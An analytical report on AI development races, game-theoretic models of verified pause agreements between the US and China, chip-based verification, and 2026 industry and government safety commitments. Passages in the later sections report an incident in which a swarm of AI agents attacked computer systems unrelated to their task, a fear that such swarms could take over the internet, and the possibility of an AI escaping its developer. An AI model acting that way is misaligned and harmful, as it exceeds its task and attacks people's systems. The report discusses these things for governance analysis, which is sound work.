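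The assumption that firms care only about profits, by contrast, makes racing look more attractive. At a constant hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 0.417 and pacing 0.400. If the owners counted a disaster as a further loss equal to about 35% of their company's value under pacing, they would prefer to pace. Owners who believed the hazard was that high, and expected a disaster to kill them and their families, would presumably count a much larger loss.

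## Verified agreements and how long they can last

Competitors find it hard to hold back when each could race ahead in secret. Rival states can try to solve this with an agreement that lets each check what the other is doing. The checks have to reveal cheating while there is still time to respond, and the state that discovers it has to be willing to respond. The burden of the checks must also be smaller than what each state gains from cooperating. Gan builds these conditions into a model of a joint pause by two countries and finds that the conditions can hold at the start of the pause but fail later, even if neither country cheats.

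### How long a halted leader stays ahead

Suppose the leading country stops improving its AI while the follower continues. The follower's own research closes the gap by a fixed amount a each month. Copying the leader's ideas also closes a fixed share δ of whatever gap remains. A gap of G therefore shrinks at the rate a + δG, and a starting gap of G₀ disappears after

T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

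The ratio u compares copying with the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops.

At its initial speed, the follower would close the gap in G₀/(a + δG₀) months, which is the leader's raw lead. It takes longer because it has less to copy as the gap narrows. Suppose the gap is 100 units, the raw lead is six months and u is 3.9. The follower starts by gaining 16.7 units a month, of which 13.3 come from copying. Halfway across the gap, copying adds 6.6 units a month, and near the end the follower gains little more than the 3.4 units a month from its own research. It catches up after 12 months, twice the raw lead.

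Nobody has measured how much a follower copies. Gan infers that copying supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, based on the AI Futures Project's judgments of the lead and the catch-up time.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same but their computing power keeps growing. In the model, computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research speed at a given level of capability every year. A follower that starts cheating at the beginning of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits two years before cheating, it needs only 5.7 months.

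### What makes cheating unprofitable

Gan assumes that survival is worth 1 to each country, that sole control of AI adds 4, and that shared control adds 2. The payoffs work as in the earlier two-country game, except that Gan also subtracts each country's costs.

| What happens | Risk of catastrophe | Value if no catastrophe | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 10% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
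| A country breaks out and its rival does not respond | 20% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 40% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma. But if a country catches its rival cheating in time, it gets a payoff of 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from continuing to wait, so its threat to restart development is credible.

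Suppose monitoring uncovers a secret programme at an average rate of m per month, and the other country has w months in which to respond. The condition for an agreement follows in four steps:

1. The chance that cheating goes unnoticed for w months is e^(−mw). The cheater gets 3.2 in that case and 1.0 otherwise, so cheating is worth 1 + 2.2e^(−mw) on average.
2. Monitoring deters cheating if this is no more than the 2.5 from cooperation. That requires mw to be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, so the least monitoring that deters is 0.383/w.
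3. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race. Monitoring costs each country 27m in the example, so neither will pay for more than 1.5/27, or about 0.056 per month.
4. The countries will pay for enough monitoring only if w is at least 0.383 × 27/1.5, or 6.9 months.

A 32% chance of catching a cheater in time is enough to deter cheating here, because a cheater has much more to lose than to gain. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Lowering that figure to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, each country would lose 5.2 from that much monitoring, more than three times its gain from cooperating.

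### When the agreement stops paying

As the time to respond shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. The table shows the value of cooperation after subtracting the cost of this monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Least monitoring that deters, per month | Payoff from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
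| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The time to respond falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for the monitoring. Changing one assumption can move this date substantially.

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
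|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

Equal safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer. In the example, committing the follower to do as much safety research as the leader lowers the risk during a joint pause from 10% to 6.8%. This makes cheating less tempting, and both countries will pay for more monitoring. Freezing computing power would help more, since its growth is the only reason the time to respond shrinks.

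Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. The assumed risks of racing are also lower than the 80% in Gan's own model of AI development. With that model's risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than restart such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart becomes credible only after six months of further safety research, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

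The game also treats losing the lead as a defeat. In the underlying model, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still finishes first after restarting. Cheating therefore benefits a country only if it can use a temporary lead, for instance to coerce its rival. Even when an agreement could hold, racing remains an equilibrium, so the two countries may never agree.

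### Plan A and the MIRI draft

The AI Futures Project published Plan A in July 2026. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to prevent a rapid acceleration driven by automated AI research. They raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, pause in 2035 at about the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. AI companies have to publish their research, but customers' conversations stay private.

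Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how the verification would work in *Introducing Plan A*. Only a few companies can design or make AI chips, so the two governments could control where new ones go. They would find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, mostly in data centres too large to hide, and move them to licensed sites where each side's auditors could inspect the other's work. The monitoring technology would take another year or two to develop. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, 80,000 Hours' interview with Plan A co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre.

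If either side broke the deal, the other would destroy the computing power its rival had built since the agreement began. Each government might hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, the United States could build in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the other side could destroy the machines without starting a war. Destroying the new machines is meant to solve the problem in Gan's model by returning both countries roughly to where they started. Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that this deal, or something like it, will happen. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does.

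The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues is stricter. It bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and requires approval and monitoring above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the ban would cover new models of a size that companies have already trained. The agreement also forbids keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip, outside monitored facilities. This limit is a much better safeguard against banned runs than against smaller runs that require approval. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and runs at half capacity, 16 of them would take about four years to reach the ban threshold but only two weeks to reach the approval threshold.

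The draft also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and access to chips. Members would respond to violations with sanctions and visa bans, and would disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Unlike Plan A, the halt has no planned end date.

Both proposals focus on chips because, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out, frontier AI needs enormous computing power, which is easier to detect than data or algorithms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave.

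Checking what the chips are doing is harder. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes recording network traffic inside a data centre and using isolated computers to check random samples of the work, so that inspectors learn as little as possible about everything else. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that countries could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

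### Guarantees built into chips

In *Part III* of their series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove what the chip had done, leaving governments to respond to violations, or it could block forbidden work automatically. If governments did not trust each other's designs, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Independent testers could also examine a random sample of devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, testing one in every 1,000 of all devices would give a 63% chance of catching at least one compromised device.

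To see when such an agreement would be stable, Aarne and Petrie set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of either catastrophe or defeat at 0. Suppose winning a race is worth W, the race carries a risk P of catastrophe, and the country that cheats first has a chance q of winning if there is no catastrophe. Neither country gains by cheating if

W × (1 − P) × q < 1.

If W is 1.5 and P is 10%, cheating is worthwhile only when q is above 74%. If P is above 1 − 1/W, or 33% here, cheating is never worthwhile. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/W, which does not follow from their condition. The same formula applies to joining an agreement: at the same W, a leader with an 80% chance of winning should join only if it thinks the risk is above 17%.

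These results assume that a country considers defeat by a rival no better than extinction. If it instead valued life under its rival at 0.5, it would gain from cheating whenever q was above 61%. Such a country needs stronger safeguards against a head start.

Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement to be more stable if the processors only report violations. A country that discovers cheating can then use its own chips to respond immediately. If the processors enforce the rules, a country that finds a way around them can race ahead while its rival's chips remain locked.

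### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that great powers can restrain each other without a treaty. Each power would threaten to sabotage any AI project that might let a rival dominate it, first with cyberattacks and, if those failed, with physical attacks on data centres. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* describes this arrangement as an uneasy balance that could escalate into war, and argues for an agreement instead.

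Sabotage doesn't require the rival's consent, and a threat of sabotage may be credible when a threat to race is not. In Gan's version with an 80% risk from racing, a leader that caught its rival cheating would not restart its own programme, but it might still disable the rival's computers. But without inspections, each country has to guess how far the other has got, so it may strike too late or attack a project that posed no threat.

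The proposed agreements keep part of this threat. Plan A specifies in advance what each side may destroy, which should make escalation less likely. The MIRI draft would let members suppress dangerous projects in countries that refused to join.

### Hidden projects and better algorithms

A government could sign an agreement and still hide some chips. Plan A's supplements, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimate that China could secretly hold 0.1–1.4% of the world's AI computing power when the deal begins. Alexander reports that a project with 1.5% would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion.

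Gan's 12 months is instead the time a follower running its normal programme would take to pass a frozen leader. If the follower used only 1.5% of its chips, the simple catch-up formula would give about 26 months. The increase is this small because research speed in the model depends on the square root of computing power, and because a small project in the formula copies as quickly as a large one. Limiting what a hidden project can copy may therefore matter as much as limiting its chips.

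Plan A makes this difficult by requiring companies to publish their research. A reader argued in the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm that could produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The reader wanted restrictions on sharing such ideas. Someone replied that Plan A already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that censorship would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant asked what would keep the deal stable if only the two governments knew such an algorithm, since each could then run it in secret.

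Plan A is designed to get most of its progress from additional chips, because hidden projects can copy algorithms but not hardware. The researcher Tom Davidson objects that this adds "dry tinder", computing power that companies could quickly turn to dangerous research if the agreement collapsed. One alternative is to limit the supply of chips, which would also slow the improvement of algorithms. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thought this might often gain 15 to 30 years. In Gan's model, it would also preserve more of the time to respond.

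Plan A puts a hidden project's chance of victory below 10% and concludes that cheating would not be worthwhile. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog replied that China might cheat anyway, since the deal would slow the United States even if the hidden project failed. In Gan's game, this motive would raise the payoff from cheating. If that payoff rose from 3.2 to 3.5, cooperation could hold only until about month 10.

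No agreement of this kind can last indefinitely. Alexander expects verification to become impossible once people can train dangerous AI on hardware a university could afford. He also notes that arms control treaties tend to lapse, and concludes that an agreement should achieve its purpose within a decade or two. The MIRI draft may need to last longer, which is one reason it restricts research as well as chips.

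### Inspections and concentrated power

Some critics say Plan A would create a surveillance state. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the plan's inspectors would visit chip factories and data centres, and compares the rules to those for addictive medicines. Secretly training a frontier model on consumer devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, so governments could leave these unregulated for now. The essay accepts that governments might later have to tax or redesign consumer chips. It also calls Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, a genuine loss of freedom.

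Inspections can also expose military and commercial secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. The monitoring cost in Gan's game does not include this risk. If the equipment is as cheap as Plan A predicts, concerns about secrecy may limit inspections more than money does.

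Whoever can switch off data centres could use that power for other purposes. Aarne and Petrie suggest requiring every major state to approve changes to the rules, and always allowing computations below a certain size. Unanimity protects each state from the others, but it also lets the state most willing to take risks block stricter rules. Plan A would instead spread AI widely. It forecasts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries will each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* warns that a government could adopt the ban on open-weight models without the measures that spread power.

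### Agreements that leave some countries out

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The researchers conclude that a halt has to cover every country, though the two leading powers could start it and attract others with security guarantees and access to AI.

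The six-month figure may be too pessimistic if it measures only the current gap, because a follower that depends on copying slows down as it catches up with a leader that has stopped. Kokotajlo makes a similar point about Chinese companies. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, then invite China to match the rules. The United States would not have to wait for a treaty, but in Gan's model some domestic limits raise the global risk if the follower keeps racing. The United States would therefore have to choose rules that preserve enough of its lead to give China time to join.

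## What companies and governments have agreed so far

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no agreement that limits AI development. Companies and governments have made many smaller commitments, most of them voluntary. How much each one reduces risk depends on what it requires, who checks compliance, and what the parties would lose by abandoning it.

### Promises from 2023 and 2024

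In 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers promised the Biden administration that they would test models before release and protect them from theft. Nvidia, IBM, Adobe and five others then made similar promises, according to *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies each agreed to publish a safety framework that defined an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below that level. But the companies chose their own limits, judged their own models, could rewrite their frameworks and faced no penalty for breaking their promises.

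In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026, which is roughly what models of a race predict for a company that expects its rivals to carry on. Anthropic lost some goodwill as a result. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reports that the organisers of a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" cited the decision. Investors seem not to have minded much. Nine months after the change, Anthropic went public in what The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) calls a record-breaking stock market debut.

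Some US states have given such promises legal force. In June 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, listed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois that the company had supported, and called for stricter federal rules like those for aircraft. California's law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they can still change it. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, more than a million times the maximum fine for a violation (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

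### A request for the means to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research, but does not ask anyone to slow down. The signatories argued that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow the whole frontier together.

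The statement doesn't commit its signatories to anything, but they include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Another signatory, John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines, wrote that it helps establish common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. A public list of senior scientists gives each company some evidence that its rivals are worried too, but the evidence is weak because people who sign a statement don't always control what their company does.

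### The statements of 12 September

Two months later, the leaders of four competing developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei, who went first, gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in an incident at OpenAI, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

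By pacing, Amodei means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, without halting training. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
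3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down by itself. The limits on speed come in the second and third steps, which depend on others.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that companies need to pace the development of frontier AI. Altman also promised to let in outside evaluators and welcomed federal safety standards. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns an AI developer, wrote that "Dario is right", referring to Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work. The article gives no terms from Musk or Hassabis, so the four leaders' agreement on the general direction does not extend to how fast development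 should proceed.

Some critics suspected that the companies wanted rules to protect them from competition. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their statements were "just another bid for regulatory capture". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially under the guidance of a company that was winning the race.

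A rule's design determines whether it protects the leading companies. If every company may advance only at the same fixed rate, the leader keeps its lead. Expensive audits also burden small companies more than large ones. But a rule that applies only to models more capable than any before them mostly restrains the leader and lets others catch up. The kind of rule the government adopts matters more than Amodei's motives.

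### The antitrust suit

Competitors who agree to hold back their products may break US antitrust law. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks. Altman replied that safety work did not have to wait for a waiver.

On 18 September, AI chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Because the leaders' statements set no common limit, an agreement may be hard to prove, and the statements did little to restrain anyone.

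The experts in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) mostly opposed a formal antitrust exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. A broad exemption could let companies raise prices or shut out newcomers in the name of safety. Without an exemption, a company can still slow down by itself and hope its rivals respond, but it takes a legal risk if it bargains with them over how much to slow down. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would avoid this risk, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

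### The White House accord

The US government did not offer such a law. Trump pushed back against the calls for a slowdown, and ABC News reports that the White House did not want to lose its edge over China. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) says the vice president prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of protection that developers of frontier models should establish:

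- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks credited Trump with getting the companies to accept responsibility for safety.

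A government task force has since tried to make the accord more definite. It adopted its charter in October, as Gold (2026) reports in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, and agreed on dates with the companies on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company should do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to check that models are safe | 31 December 2026 |
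| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a schedule for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Put minimum standards for those controls into effect | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that the company is complying | 31 January 2027 |

These commitments remain voluntary, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. The dates help a little, because outsiders can tell whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. All six companies could meet every deadline without a completed audit. The auditors will also work for the companies they judge. The four layers don't specify how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to stop.

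### Outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI have done more than the accord's deadlines require by admitting evaluators who publish their findings. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of the nonprofit METR had received access similar to employees'. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. The company cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

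OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

The evaluators have less power over AI companies than bank examiners have over banks. A bank can't send its examiners away, and they work for an authority that can punish it. The evaluators need the company's continued consent. When they find a problem, the company decides what to do about it, and their main power is to make the problem public.

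Outside evaluations can make secret racing harder. METR now works inside two of the leading rivals, so each has some independent evidence of what the other is doing. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times. Rivals would need to know facts like this before agreeing on a common speed. But such findings could also alarm them into racing harder, and delays in publishing them would give a cheating company more time before anyone noticed.

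### Talks between the United States and China

Amodei accepts that democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. Berkowitz quotes his warning that if they slow down more than that, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. Sacks and other critics think that even a smaller slowdown would help China catch up. A delay reduces the American lead only if every American company delays. If the lead is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimated, a six-week delay across the industry would cut it by roughly a quarter.

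At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed to a new round of discussions about AI safety. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former US officials argued such talks would also teach Washington about China's progress and weaknesses. In September, negotiators considered a system for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, describe the mistrust hindering this effort, including accusations of AI theft.

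When Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both and reports that the next exchange is due by November. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

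*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit produced no formal AI agreement. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI threatens humanity, while Xi said the technology must develop under human control. A week after the visit, a headline in The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), suggested that Trump did not want the cooperation to go much further.

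On 11 November, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries had begun a dialogue on AI. Exchanging views does not commit either country to a limit. The incident channel could be useful sooner, because if an AI system escaped its developer and attacked computers in the other country, a quick explanation might keep that country's government from treating the attack as an act of war.

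ABC News reports that Amodei ranks possible agreements by difficulty. A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Testing models before release under a global standards body would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Amodei compares a speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but let each country keep its deterrent. The comparison is encouraging, but inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can measure how fast an AI system is improving.

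### Other international efforts

Wider international meetings have moved away from this subject. MeriTalk contrasts the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories and concentrated on AI safety, with the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which stresses "industry-led voluntary measures". The US delegation rejected global governance of AI at the New Delhi summit, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), published by the G20 Research Group and dated ten days before the September statements, opens with productivity, factories and economic growth.

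These declarations would not prevent the United States and China from making a separate deal. But the halt MIRI proposes, which would cover every country, would need a forum where governments at least discuss limits, and governments have not been building one at their recent meetings.

### Whether anyone has slowed down

The clearest evidence of a slowdown comes from Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published by the company's head on 30 November, still calls a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but describes several voluntary steps. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will wait longer if its safety work is not ready. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security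 issues. Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei argues that a six-week delay is "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). That makes the delay a real commercial sacrifice, but it is little evidence of how much the delay improved safety. In Gan's model of a single developer, a six-week pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its normal pace, would lower the risk of catastrophe from 75% to about 71%. Anthropic has rivals who did not stop, so slowing its own progress probably reduced the risk by less than this. The security work may have reduced it more than the slowdown did.

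Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days at first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that if only six more generations of models separate us from a loss of control, 14-day waits would add up to 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months.

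Even these totals overstate the delay, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Suppose each new model makes research 25% faster than the one before. Two weeks with the older model then produce as much progress as 11.2 days with the new one, so the rule delays research by 2.8 days per generation, or 17 days over six. A 90-day wait would delay it by 18 days per generation. The delay is longer if new models speed up research more, which is also when it is needed most. The rule also gives testers two weeks with a finished model before that model helps develop its successors.

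Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally, a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). Scott Alexander has argued against it. Stopping would be a stronger signal than a six-week delay. How much it would reduce the risk depends on whether rivals and governments followed, or whether rivals used the customers and staff they gained to go faster.

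Elsewhere there is little sign of a slowdown. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, as Basu reports. In mid-November, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked second in the world (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). METR found that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, 2026).

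Developers probably began work on most of those models before September, so the METR trend could not yet show a slowdown that began in September. Anthropic's delay will affect models released in 2027. As of early December, the evidence shows that one company has postponed one training run while the industry is still moving fast.

### Lower risk now or easier cooperation later

Some of these steps reduce danger even if nobody ever signs a treaty. Others matter mainly because they could make a later agreement possible.

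| Step | Who checks | Cost of breaking it | Direct effect on risk | Effect on later cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' statement | Nobody | None | None | Shows that rivals share the same worry |
| White House accord | Auditors hired by the companies | Bad publicity | Some, if the controls work | May produce common standards |
| Outside evaluators | The evaluators themselves | Bad publicity | Some, if companies act on their findings | Lets rivals learn about each other's progress |
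| Anthropic's training delay | Mostly Anthropic | Bad publicity | Small from lost time, perhaps more from better security | Sets an example |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Mostly Anthropic | Bad publicity | Very small | Tests a rule that a law could extend |
| State transparency laws | State governments | Fines | Some, if frameworks are strict | Gives governments information |
| US–China incident channel | Nobody | Loss of trust | Some, in a crisis | Builds a habit of talking |

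A step that only prepares for cooperation can be worth as much as one that works immediately. Suppose an agreement would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and better tools for pacing AI development raise the chance of that agreement by two percentage points. The tools would lower the risk by 0.2 points, as much as a safeguard that directly removes a hundredth of the risk. But they achieve nothing if no agreement follows, and they can do harm if politicians treat them as a substitute for an agreement.

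Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, raises a similar doubt about Anthropic's "race to the top", its strategy of adopting good practices in the hope that competitors will copy them. Amodei says rivals do copy a practice once they hear that it helped Anthropic recruit people, but he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz therefore objects that Anthropic's example encourages a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practices. He also considers even the best of those practices far from adequate.

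The two agree on what a federal law should not override. Amodei wants it to set minimum standards that states may exceed, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. The law would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, and some way to control the pace of frontier development. Liability gives companies a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, but it is a weak deterrent against catastrophe because no company could pay for the damage and courts might no longer exist to order payment.
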